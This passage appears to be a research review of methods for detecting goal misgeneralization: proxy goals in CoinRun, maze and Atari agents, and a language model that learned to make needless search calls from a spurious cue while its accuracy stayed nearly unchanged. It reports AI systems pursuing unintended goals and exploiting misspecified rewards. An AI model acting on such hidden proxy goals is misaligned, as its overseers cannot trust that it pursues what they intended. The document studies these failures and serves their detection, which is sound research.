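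The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, by reinforcement learning on 1,000 questions. Half were factual, for which a search helps, and half were mathematical, for which Python helps. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, whatever tools the model used. The researchers added a cue to every question in one half and left the other half unchanged. One of these cues was a line resembling a web index entry, placed before each factual question. The line had no bearing on whether a question needed a search, but in training it appeared only on questions where searching usually helped.

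The test moves the cue to questions of the other kind. For an arithmetic problem, a pair would look like this:

| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Without the cue | A shop sells 14 pens a day at 3 dollars each. How much does it take in over 5 days? |
| With the cue | Source: WEB_INDEX_742. A shop sells 14 pens a day at 3 dollars each. How much does it take in over 5 days? |

The measure is the difference between the rates at which the model calls the tool in the two versions:

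$$\Delta\text{Tool} = \hat{\pi}(T_s \mid x_c, a) - \hat{\pi}(T_s \mid x_c)$$

Here $x_c$ is the question, $a$ is the cue, $T_s$ is the tool that went with the cue in training, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the observed rate of calls. Because the question is the same on both sides, its difficulty and subject cancel out. Yang and colleagues count a positive difference as a spurious correlation only if the tool also gives no advantage on the question, since otherwise the cue might have prompted a useful call.

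They trained a separate model for each of three cues that suggest searching: the index line, a tag reading "REFERENCE", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, a format common in systems that retrieve documents. They then tested on DeepMath, the source of the mathematical training questions, and on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems not used in training. The figures are percentages, given first with the cue and then without it.

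| Cue in training | Test questions | Search calls | $\Delta$Tool | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index line | GSM8K | 40.1 / 0.9 | +39.2 | 83.0 / 84.4 |
| Index line | DeepMath | 22.6 / 2.7 | +19.9 | 53.4 / 54.0 |
| Reference tag | GSM8K | 21.3 / 1.2 | +20.1 | 86.4 / 89.2 |
| Reference tag | DeepMath | 9.5 / 1.8 | +7.7 | 56.4 / 57.8 |
| Answer format | GSM8K | 9.5 / 0.0 | +9.5 | 81.6 / 93.4 |
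| Answer format | DeepMath | 23.4 / 1.7 | +21.7 | 48.8 / 57.4 |

With the index line, search calls on GSM8K rose by 39.2 percentage points, while accuracy differed by only 1.4 points. Someone who checked only the answers would have missed the shortcut almost entirely, because the model can search needlessly, ignore the results and still solve the problem. The cue raised the search rate by only 0.1 points in the untrained model and 1.4 points in a model trained on the same questions without any cue, so nearly all of the increase comes from the correlation in training.

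Programming-related cues had no such effect. Yang and colleagues attached them to the mathematical half and measured the rate of needless Python calls on factual questions. The header of a Python notebook cell changed the rate by −0.3 points and a "CODE" tag by +0.7. A line that normally opens a Python script raised it by 5.2 points, but the same line raised it by 3.4 points in the untrained model and by 4.1 in the model trained without cues, so the increase is little evidence of even a weak shortcut.

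Yang and colleagues' explanation is that a shortcut forms only once the model has learned to use the tool well. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 percent during training, while accuracy on mathematical questions stayed between 45 and 50 percent. But the programming cues might also have been poor ones, so the researchers swapped the cues between the two halves to separate the two explanations. Search cues on mathematical questions again produced no clear increase in needless Python calls. Programming cues on factual questions, where the model did learn to search, raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. A strong shortcut appeared only when the model had learned the task and the cue suited the tool.

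The swap is good evidence that the meaning of the cue matters. The evidence that competence matters is weaker, because the only task the model learned well was also the only one that called for searching. A more direct test would be to train the model until it mastered the mathematical questions, then repeat the experiment with programming cues. Each condition also had only one training run of 30 steps. On GSM8K questions without a cue, the three models in the table ranged from 84.4 to 93.4 percent correct, so differences of a few points in accuracy mean little. The increase in search calls from 0.9 to 40.1 percent is far too large to dismiss on those grounds.

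Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably the answer-format cue correlated with searching. When 80 percent of the training questions with the cue were factual, the cue still raised searches on DeepMath by 11.7 points. At 70 percent, the effect was zero. It is unknown whether the threshold is the same for other cues and longer training.

To remove the shortcut, they changed the reward. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, read the question and each tool call and decided whether a competent model could have answered correctly without the tool. Every unnecessary call cost half a point:

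$$r^{\text{total}} = r^{\text{task}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of unnecessary calls})$$

Under the new reward, a correct answer with two unnecessary searches earned no more than a wrong answer with none. Unnecessary searches fell to between 0 and 0.3 percent for all three cues, and accuracy was no lower than in training without a cue. The new reward specifies which tool the agent should use, which the original did not, as long as the judging model is right about which calls are necessary.

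These results show a shortcut in choosing tools, which is not necessarily a goal. A model that searches whenever it sees the index line may still be trying to answer the question and just have a bad habit of starting that way. The pairs do not show that it would give up anything to search. To test that, a tester would need scenarios where each search uses up something, such as time the model needs to answer.

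### What can go wrong in construction

An edit often changes more than the tester intended. In the tool-use study, the answer-format cue is also an instruction. Accuracy on GSM8K was 11.8 points lower with the cue than without it, even though it caused the fewest needless searches there, so something other than searching probably lowered the accuracy. The index line is a cleaner test because it doesn't instruct the model how to respond.

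The gem-and-line test did not fully separate the two features. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a few yellow pixels on the red line, and the gem was a slightly different yellow from the line used in training. In some mazes one object also blocked the way to the other, so the agent had to touch the first even if it was heading for the second. They redrew the objects in pure colours and used mazes without dead ends, where there is always a way round. An agent can still step on an object by accident. To measure how often this happens, Ramanauskas and Şimşek made one of the two objects invisible. Agents heading for a yellow line stepped on the invisible object about 20 percent of the time. An agent that reaches one object first in 80 percent of trials may therefore have as strong a preference for it as the test can measure.

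Moving a target can also make the task harder, so the agent may do worse for reasons unrelated to its goal. Arghal and colleagues found that their model chose fewer optimal moves as grids got larger and walls denser and, in the larger grids, as the goal got further away. To check whether layout mattered apart from difficulty, they reflected grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, transposed them, or swapped the start with the goal. These edits preserve grid size, wall density and shortest path length, and none had a statistically significant effect. A tester can use the same edits as a control. If an agent behaves the same when a maze is mirrored but differently when the cheese is moved, difficulty and unfamiliarity are less likely to be the cause.

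Matching grids this way also works for added objects. Arghal and colleagues built grids with two equally short paths to the goal, placed a useless key on one path, and paired each grid with an identical one that had no key. The model picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs. A model indifferent to the key might still prefer that path for some other reason, such as a habit of moving right before moving down, so a better baseline than 50 percent is how often the model takes the same path when the key is missing.

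Other edits leave it unclear what the agent should do. In one test, an agent rewarded for reaching a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Langosco and colleagues call choosing the gem goal misgeneralization only if the agent "is meant to collect lines and not gems". The training reward can't settle which object the agent should choose, so the test shows which feature the agent relies on but not that its choice was wrong. The corner maze avoids this problem because the agent should still reach the cheese after it is moved.

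One remedy is to keep the real target in the test and add a decoy that shares only one of its features. Given a choice between a yellow line and a yellow gem, an agent with the intended goal should choose the line nearly every time, while an agent that goes by colour alone should choose each about equally often. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ran this type of test on 512 agents trained to reach a white line and found two that did not prefer it to a yellow line, so those two had clearly failed to learn the intended target.

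Finally, the agent may be unable to perceive the edit. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and then shrinks the image to 64 by 64 for the agent. In large mazes, this leaves an object only a pixel or two across, or removes it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that shrinking made the line invisible about half the time, and the gem about 20 percent of the time. Suppose that an agent has no preference between the two, goes to whichever one it can see, and reaches either equally often when it sees both or neither. It will then reach the gem first in

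$$0.5 + \frac{0.8 - 0.5}{2} = 0.65$$

of trials. The reported 89 percent is still well above that, but 65 percent is a fairer baseline than 50. Ramanauskas and Şimşek avoided the problem by using only 5-by-5 mazes, in which the shapes remain visible to the agent.

The agent also needs information about the consequences of its actions. If the agent with the anti-expert partner had not received its penalties as an input, it could not have known that the partner's order was wrong, and following the partner would have been reasonable under the intended goal.

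If the agent is a language model, the tester can ask it factual questions about the situation it is acting in. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, did this with systems that pick an agent's next action from a list without writing out any reasoning. For each choice of action, they also asked about facts such as what the agent was carrying or whether its last action had worked. They asked each question separately so that no answer could influence another. In the six most accurate systems, 73 to 85 percent of wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. When the researchers changed a stated policy, systems often read the new rule correctly but acted on it in only 22 to 72 percent of cases.

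The same check works for a held-out scenario. If a model can report where the goal square is and that the grid has no door, but still goes for the key, misreading the grid is unlikely to explain its behavior. But the questions have to cover everything the decision depends on. Li and colleagues' criterion is that, for any set of correct answers, at least one action must be right in every situation that shares those answers. "Is there cheese in the maze?" fails because the answer is yes wherever the cheese is, while the right first move depends on the cheese's location.

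## Telling a wrong goal from lost skill

When an agent perceives a changed scenario correctly but scores badly in it, the return alone does not show whether the agent pursued a proxy goal or lost its skill. For example, a CoinRun agent that collects the moved coin in 40 percent of episodes has an average undiscounted return of 4 out of 10, whether it ran past the coin in the other 60 percent or died before reaching it.

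### Counting outcomes

The simplest remedy is to record how each episode ends. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents that differed in how often the coin was placed at random during training. They counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck before reaching the coin or the end of the level. They counted goal misgeneralization when the agent missed the coin but reached the end.

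The researchers counted deaths on levels from the training environment, but counted missed coins on levels where the coin had moved. The difference in levels probably matters little in CoinRun, because only the coin's position changes. An edit that moved the target into a more dangerous part of the level could raise the death rate, so counting every outcome on the test levels is safer.

A death also hides where the agent was going. Suppose that in 1,000 test episodes an agent dies before it gets as far as the coin in 200, collects the coin in 320 and passes it without collecting it in 480. It collects 32 percent of the coins overall, but 40 percent of those it had a chance to collect, and only the second figure is evidence about its goal.

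Even 40 percent means little without a comparison, since a character running through a level will hit some coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore measured how often an agent would have touched an invisible coin, which gives the hit rate of a policy that ignores the coin. If that rate were 30 percent in the example, the agent would be collecting about one in seven of the coins it would otherwise have missed.

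Even CoinRun agents trained with the coin always at the end missed the moved coin less often than the baseline predicts. Seeing the coin therefore changed their behaviour a little, which complicates the usual account that the agent ignores it. The agents may have had a weak preference for the coin and a much stronger one for moving right. Alternatively, seeing an object in an unusual place may have altered their jumps in a way that happened to hit the coin more often. Outcome counts are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

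Counting wrong-goal failures also depends on having a proxy in mind. Langosco and colleagues knew to check whether the agent reached the end of the level. If an agent had skilfully reached some other spot and waited there, they would have classified it as stuck.

### Agents and devices

A more general test is to check whether any goal on a long list explains the agent's route. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two types of explanation for a system's behaviour. A *device* explanation is a rule that turns observations directly into actions. An *agent* explanation consists of a goal and the prediction that the system will mostly take the best actions to achieve it.

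The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people treat a system as having goals when this helps them predict what it will do. "It wants to reach the ground" does not explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, whereas Newtonian physics predicts the path directly. A goal is more useful for predicting the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network's mechanical description is a vast list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. A thermostat falls in between, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

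Langosco and colleagues adapted the test to goal misgeneralization. For a route $\tau$ through the environment, they calculate two probabilities:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The left-hand sum runs over possible goals $R$. Each term multiplies the probability that an agent with that goal would take the route by the prior weight $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$, which expresses how plausible the goal was beforehand. The right-hand sum does the same for devices $d$. If agents and devices are equally likely at the outset, the probability that the system is an agent is

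$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average over its test routes. If the reward is low but $p_{\text{dev}}$ is higher on average, that suggests a capability failure.

A small calculation shows how this works. In the grid world of Orseau and colleagues, a system can move in four directions, and the possible goals are four coloured balloons. An agent takes a best action for its balloon with some fixed probability, and the calculation averages over all values of that probability. A device knows only its last move and what is in the square ahead. Suppose the system takes ten steps right along an open row, straight towards a red balloon further on:

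- For an agent that wants the red balloon, the average probability of ten best actions is 1/11. The red balloon has a quarter of the prior weight and the other balloons add almost nothing, so $p_{\text{agt}}$ is about 1/44.
- For a device, all ten steps happen in the same situation, and the corresponding average gives $p_{\text{dev}} = 3! \times 10!/13! = 1/286$.

The probability of an agent is then about 0.87. Suppose the system reaches the balloon on its next step and then continues for another ten steps, moving away from every balloon. The likelihood of this path under the device explanation falls only to about 1 in 7,000, because "keep going right" still fits, while its likelihood under the agent explanation falls below 1 in 10 million. The verdict is therefore "device", even though the behavior resembles that of the CoinRun agent running past the coin. If the list of goals had also included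 the far end of the row, $p_{\text{agt}}$ would have been about 1/110 and the verdict would have been "agent". The test can detect a goal only if the list contains it or something close to it.

Langosco and colleagues ran their version on a 20-by-20 grid. Their list of goals contained every accessible square and the target's current position. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

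| Route | Reaches the target? | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | $P(\text{agent} \mid \tau)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the target in its usual place | Yes | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the usual place after the target has moved | No | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves from an unfamiliar start | Only by luck | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest path to the target wherever it is | Yes | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

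For the misgeneralizing policy in the second row, the gap of 15.9 means that the route is about eight million times more probable ($e^{15.9}$) under the agent explanation. The policy is pursuing a goal, and its low reward shows that the goal is wrong. The robust policy in the last row is also classified as an "agent", so the test can't distinguish a right goal from a wrong one without the reward.

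The third row represents a policy that memorized one path. From a new start it moves at random for 50 steps, unless it crosses that path. The device explanation is favored, but only by about 14 to 1. Guessing each of 50 moves among four directions gives a score of $50 \times \log 4 = 69.3$, almost exactly the device score in the table. The device explanation therefore predicts the route about as well as guessing does, and the verdict of "device" means only that no goal predicts it better.

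This checks the definition more than it tests real agents. The researchers generated the routes by rule, so the misgeneralizing policy took perfect shortest paths to a square on the list. Trained agents behave less neatly. The keys-and-chests agent, for example, heads for one key after another, which can't be explained by a single goal square. Orseau and colleagues allow for changes of goal by giving an agent a small probability of switching at each step, but Langosco and colleagues left this out.

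The method does not scale well, for two reasons. First, a sensible list of goals with prior weights is hard to write for a complex environment. A grid has a few hundred squares, but the possible goals in CoinRun include places, objects, colours, directions and combinations of these. Second, the tester has to predict how an agent with each goal would behave. A planning algorithm can do this in a grid, but CoinRun might require training a separate agent for every goal. One training run took Langosco and colleagues about 30 GPU hours, so 400 candidate goals would take about 12,000 GPU hours.

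### Scoring goal-directedness

A newer measure replaces the verdict with a score for each goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, as how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For a policy $\pi$ and a goal $U$, in an environment where the policy sees the full state,

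$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $|A|$ is the number of actions. The model policy $\pi_\beta$ favours actions that serve $U$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly. At $\beta = 0$ it acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches optimal play. Using the best-fitting $\beta$ makes it possible to detect pursuit of $U$ in both clumsy and expert agents.

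In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese to its left or right, and it moves towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best model gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log-probability is $0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 = -0.50$. For random guessing, the average is $\log 0.5 = -0.69$. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

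The same formula separates a wrong goal from lost skill. Imagine three mice trained with the cheese always on the right, all of which learned to go right every time. In training, each scores 0.69 both for "get the cheese" and for "be on the right". The tester then puts the cheese on either side with equal probability:

| Behaviour in the test | Finds the cheese | MEG for the cheese | MEG for the right side |
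|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese | 100% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes right | 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| Moves at random | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The last two mice find the cheese equally often, so their returns are the same. Only the score for the right side distinguishes them.

But MEG compares a goal with random behaviour, not with a simple rule. The second mouse may just have a habit of turning right and would still get the maximum score. Orseau and colleagues' test does include such habits, as devices, among the possible explanations. A high MEG therefore shows that the mouse's behaviour wasn't random, but not that it had a goal. MEG also ignores direction, so a mouse that always fled from the cheese would also score 0.69 for the goal of reaching it.

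Low scores are just as ambiguous. If a tester tests only a few goals and the agent scores low on all of them, the tester cannot tell whether the agent has lost skill or has a goal that is not among them. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a 4-by-10 grid with a goal square, a cliff and a wind that sometimes blows the agent off course. As they made an optimal policy act at random more often, its score fell towards zero, even when a small neural network searched for the best-fitting goal.

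In a second experiment, the researchers enlarged the goal region from one square to four along each of two edges. The score for the real reward fell even though the policies were still optimal, because more policies do well when the target is easy to reach. For the same reason, a held-out scenario is more informative if an agent is unlikely to reach either target by accident.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that the measure can't separate a means from an end in some environments. If an agent affects a target only through an intermediate variable that carries all the relevant information, it scores at least as high for goal-directedness towards that variable as towards the target. For example, in a game where each key opened a chest automatically, an agent would score at least as high for keys as for chests, whichever was its goal.

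Calculating MEG requires running different policies in the environment, which may be intractable when the environment is large. The score also depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any deterministic policy looks perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little. The score holds only for the situations in which the tester measured it, as the training scores of the three mice illustrate. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals might be those that still predict behaviour when the situation changes, but leave that to future work.

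### Making the task easier

A tester can try to rule out lost skill by making the task easier, rather than by measuring goal-directedness. If an agent does worse on a simpler version of a game it has mastered, added difficulty cannot be the reason. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* applies this reasoning to Atari games with HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations of 33 games. The games' source code is not public, so the researchers change them by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game runs.

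The idea grew out of a discovery about Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so their heights closely match. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents whose intermediate concepts, including relations between objects, can be inspected. These concepts revealed that Pong agents rely on the opponent's paddle. The usual maps of which parts of the screen influence a network had been misleading, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected for an agent that understood the game.

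The LazyEnemy variation breaks this correlation. Whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, the program keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to its previous height, so the paddle stays still until the agent hits the ball back. The ball behaves as before, so an agent that tracks it should do no worse.

The main experiment covered 32 variations of 17 games. Each agent had trained only on the original game, in most cases for 200 million frames, and played 30 episodes of each version. For comparison, 160 people recruited online each played one of 15 games, and the researchers analysed the results of 128. Participants practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 minutes and then played one variation for 15 more.

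The table shows six of the 15 games, with the score on the original game followed by the score on the variation. PPO is a widely used training algorithm, and IMPALA is one designed for training on many machines at once.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 18 / −15 | 9 / 6 | −15.2 / −12.2 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 31 / 8 | 33 / 35 | 17.7 / 35.8 |
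| Frostbite: ice floes stand still in line | 301 / 9 | 281 / 0 | 1,373 / 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,525 / 0 | 6,244 / 0 | 460 / 2,431 |
| Boxing: the player's figure is red | 99 / −1 | 94 / −3 | −2.8 / −0.9 |
| MsPacman: a different maze | 7,225 / 357 | 3,652 / 631 | 997 / 674 |

People improved on 13 of the 15 games, and by a lot on 11 of them. They did slightly worse on BankHeist, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player, and clearly worse on MsPacman. IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games, and the other algorithms that learn from raw images generally lost more.

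To compare games with different scoring, the researchers subtract a random player's score from each result and express the change in this margin as a share of the original. A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's in a game to 21, and a random player scores about −20.6. On this measure, the PPO agent lost about 85 percent of its margin, IMPALA lost 10 percent, and people gained 55 percent.

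IMPALA's result suggests that the Pong shortcut is common but not inevitable. The input also matters. Two versions of PPO that saw only masked images of the objects, with the background removed, fell from 18 and 19 to 12. The earlier Pong work's inspectable agents, which choose actions with decision trees, lost less than 30 percent on 9 of the 15 games.

The human comparison is weaker than it looks. Its 128 participants were spread over 15 games, so each game had only eight or nine. In Pong, the 95 percent intervals run from −18 to −10 for the original and from −17 to −6 for the variation, so the improvement may be due to chance. Participants also always played the variation last, when they had more practice, and they could keep learning as they played it, which the agents could not. For most games the human gains are too large for this to matter much, but they show that a person can quickly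 master the variation, not that a fixed set of skills carries over unchanged.

A better control is an agent trained on the variation itself. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller study, trained PPO agents for 10 million frames on each version. In Pong, the scores of agents trained on the original fell from 16.0 to −12.6 against the lazy opponent, while agents trained against that opponent scored 18.1. This type of agent can therefore learn to play the variation well, and the drop comes from what the first group had learned.

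The same control gives a different result for Kangaroo. The player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to her joey, and the variation removes everything that could harm her on the way. PPO agents trained on the original game scored 0 on the variation, but so did agents trained on the variation itself. Removing the monkeys also removes the points for punching them, and the remaining reward is too far away for these agents to find. A variation that is easier for a person, who can see the joey and guess that it matters, may be harder for an agent that first has to find the reward by chance.

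Kangaroo also has a misspecified reward. Fighting monkeys earns about 4.5 times as much as reaching the joey, which is the aim stated in the game's manual. An agent that punches monkeys in the original game is doing what it was rewarded for in training. Its score of 0 in the variation may show only that it never learned the way up to the joey.

### A shortcut or a goal

A large drop in score on an easier game, with a control like the one for Pong, is good evidence that the agent relied on a shortcut, but much weaker evidence that it had a proxy goal. In Boxing, the variation changes only the colour of the player's figure, yet the PPO agent's score fell from 99 to −1. The agent probably could no longer recognize its own figure, which is a failure of perception. The score gives no reason to think that it was pursuing a different goal.

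The Pong agents' behavior can be interpreted in two ways. Delfosse and colleagues describe the agents in the HackAtari study as learning to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, and they cite this, like CoinRun, as an example of goal misgeneralization. On this interpretation, the agent's goal is to stay level with the other paddle, and hitting the ball is a by-product.

On the other reading, the agent is still trying to return the ball but judges the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. The later HackAtari study describes the mechanism this way, though it too calls the result misalignment. Langosco and colleagues associate an agent's capabilities with its understanding of how the environment works, and its goal with the reward it pursues. By that standard, misjudging the ball's position is a capability failure, even though a spurious correlation caused it. The distinction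 matters because more accurate perception would help an agent whose goal is to return the ball, but not one whose goal is to match the paddle.

The second reading seems more likely. To win a point in Pong, a player has to send the ball where the opponent cannot reach it, and an agent that cared only about staying level would have no reason to do so. The PPO agent won the original game by about 18 points. This is not conclusive, because a habit of standing slightly above or below the opponent's paddle might also produce winning shots.

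LazyEnemy cannot distinguish a wrong goal from lost skill, because the agent would go to the wrong height in either case. Shah and colleagues require that an agent be capable of the intended goal in the new situation, and neither people's scores nor those of other agents trained on the variation establish that this agent is. A tester could establish it by hiding the opponent in some training episodes, so that the agent has to learn to find the ball by sight, while the ball and the opponent's paddle still move together in the rest. If the agent could return the ball with the opponent hidden but went back to following the paddle when a lazy opponent appeared, lack of skill would no longer explain the failure. It might still be relying on the wrong cue out of habit, so the tester would also have to check whether it gives up points to stay level with the paddle when the ball's position is unmistakable.

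## Working out which goal the agent has learned

A failed test can rule out the intended goal but leave several proxies possible. In CoinRun, for example, the agent may be heading for the right-hand end of the level or for the wall there. To tell which, a tester needs another scenario in which these two goals would lead to different actions.

### A wall the agent can pass through

In ordinary CoinRun levels, "move right" and "go to the wall" lead to the same spot, because the character cannot get past the wall. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent whose goal is to be at the wall should stop there, or turn back after passing through it. Their agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and kept moving right every time. If it had a 3 percent chance of stopping in each episode, the probability of seeing no stops in 114 episodes would be only about 3 percent.

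That is strong evidence that the agent isn't trying to reach the wall. But it doesn't show that the agent has learned "move right", because an agent that had learned "get as far as possible from the start" would also go through the wall. A mirrored level, with the start on the right and open ground on both sides, would distinguish between these two goals.

### What the critic values

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with PPO, an *actor-critic* method, so a tester can examine the critic as well as the actor. The actor is the policy, which picks the actions. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come from the current situation, and training uses its estimates to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. In their agents, the actor and the critic share the layers that process the image.

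Since the critic outputs a number for any image, the researchers could compare its outputs on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

The permeable wall then revealed a mismatch between the actor and the critic. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the character stood just left of the wall, where the coin usually lay in training, but the actor kept going. The actor's behaviour fits "move right", the critic's estimates fit "get to the wall", and neither fits "get the coin". The researchers call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

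The critic predicts reward and never acts, so it is a stretch to say that it has a goal. Even so, its estimates are a poor guide to what the actor will do. Anyone relying on them would have expected the agent to stop at the wall. Langosco and colleagues add that an actor could go wrong in this way even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation.

Maps of which pixels most affected the critic's estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. They sometimes highlighted enemies and saws too, and it was often unclear whether a highlighted object raised or lowered the estimate. Comparing scenes with and without the coin gives better evidence, because only the coin changes.

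The actor and critic may differ because their tasks call for different information. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) gave the actor and critic separate image-processing networks and trained them on Procgen games. Compared with a shared network, the critic's network carried 35 percent more information about which training level an image came from, and the actor's carried 20 percent less. The CoinRun agents used a shared network, so this result makes the difference between their actor and critic less surprising but does not explain it.

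### An agent that sometimes goes for the cheese

An agent may not follow the same goal everywhere, although all of the above assumes that it does. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a maze agent that Langosco's group had trained with the cheese somewhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. They collected about 5,000 mazes with a *decision square*, where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge. The agent reached the cheese in about 71 percent of them and ran to the corner in others.

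Mini and colleagues then tried to predict whether the agent would go to the cheese or the corner from three distances: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. Their statistical model was right in 82.4 percent of mazes it had not been fitted to, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance from the decision square mattered even after they allowed for the number of steps. The agent seems to be drawn to cheese that looks close on the screen, even when walls make the route long.

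They conclude that the agent has several goals and that the maze affects which one it pursues. I find this plausible, but predictions based on the three distances make only about 38 percent fewer errors than always guessing the same outcome, which leaves much of the choice unexplained.

They also found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer of the network tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activity of those channels with activity recorded in a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes. When the replacement activity came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, the move changed in 11 percent. The network therefore represents the cheese's position and uses it to choose moves, so a failure to detect the cheese is not a good general explanation for the agent's trips to the corner.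 A tester who tried only mazes with distant cheese would have had no reason to suspect that the cheese's position affected the agent's moves.

### A thousand agents and a yellow line

A tester may also consider the wrong candidate goals. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that colour was too simple a description of what an agent trained on a yellow line had learned, although it had seemed to fit in the original gem-and-line test.

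Their small maze cut a training run from about 40 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes, so they could train over 1,000 agents and evaluate them on more than 10 million episodes. Most experiments used 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the levels it trains on. Every agent in a test played the same 1,000 new levels.

They measured two things for each agent:

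- Preference is the share of levels in which the agent reaches a given object before the other one. Because of accidental contacts, a share of 80 percent counts as a full preference.
- Skill is the average number of steps before the agent reaches either object. A trained agent needs about 4 and a randomly moving one about 96.

With 1,000 levels, chance shifts an agent's preference by about three percentage points at most, so larger differences between agents are not due to chance. The skill measure, the average number of steps, is cruder because an agent that gets stuck in a minority of levels can average 200 steps even if it usually needs 4. Such cases were rare.

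Most of the first 100 agents kept their skill and preferred the yellow gem to the red line, and several had no preference. The researchers then replaced the red line with a green one. Many agents now preferred the line, although agents looking only for yellow should have chosen the gem again. Others stayed with the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain this by how the agent receives its image, as three separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so a yellow line shows up in two of the grids, and an agent can learn to find it through either. On a black background, the objects look like this:

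| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training target) | Line | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |

An agent that relies on the green channel sees the green line exactly as it saw the training target and cannot see the red line. It should therefore prefer the green line to the gem, and the gem to the red line. Someone who ran only the first test would conclude that the agent follows shape, while someone who ran only the second would conclude that it follows colour. An agent that relies on the red channel should make the opposite choice in each test.

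To check the explanation, the researchers trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, because the original textures favour some colours over others. The results for red and green lines became much more alike. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, as expected if they had learned to use both channels. Agents that preferred the green line to the red line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and the first preference accounted for 56 percent of the variation in the second.

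That is good support, but the explanation is incomplete. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well. Another 100 agents trained on a red line, which appears in only one channel, so they had no choice of channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected these agents not to have this problem. But when the agents were offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for each, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain this.

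### A verdict on one network

The agents that chose the green line and those that chose the gem differed only in their random seed. A finding about an agent's goal therefore applies only to the network tested, and another network trained the same way may have learned a different goal.

Some learned goals may be too rare to show up in a small number of training runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested each of their 512 white-line agents on 11 pairs of objects, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. If one network in 512 does this, a researcher who trains ten has about a 2 percent chance of seeing a case, and one who trains 100 has about an 18 percent chance. A search this large can also turn up odd results by chance. Another agent's preferences among cyan, yellow and purple lines were circular, but all of them were between 45 and 50 percent,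 and the researchers attributed this to chance.

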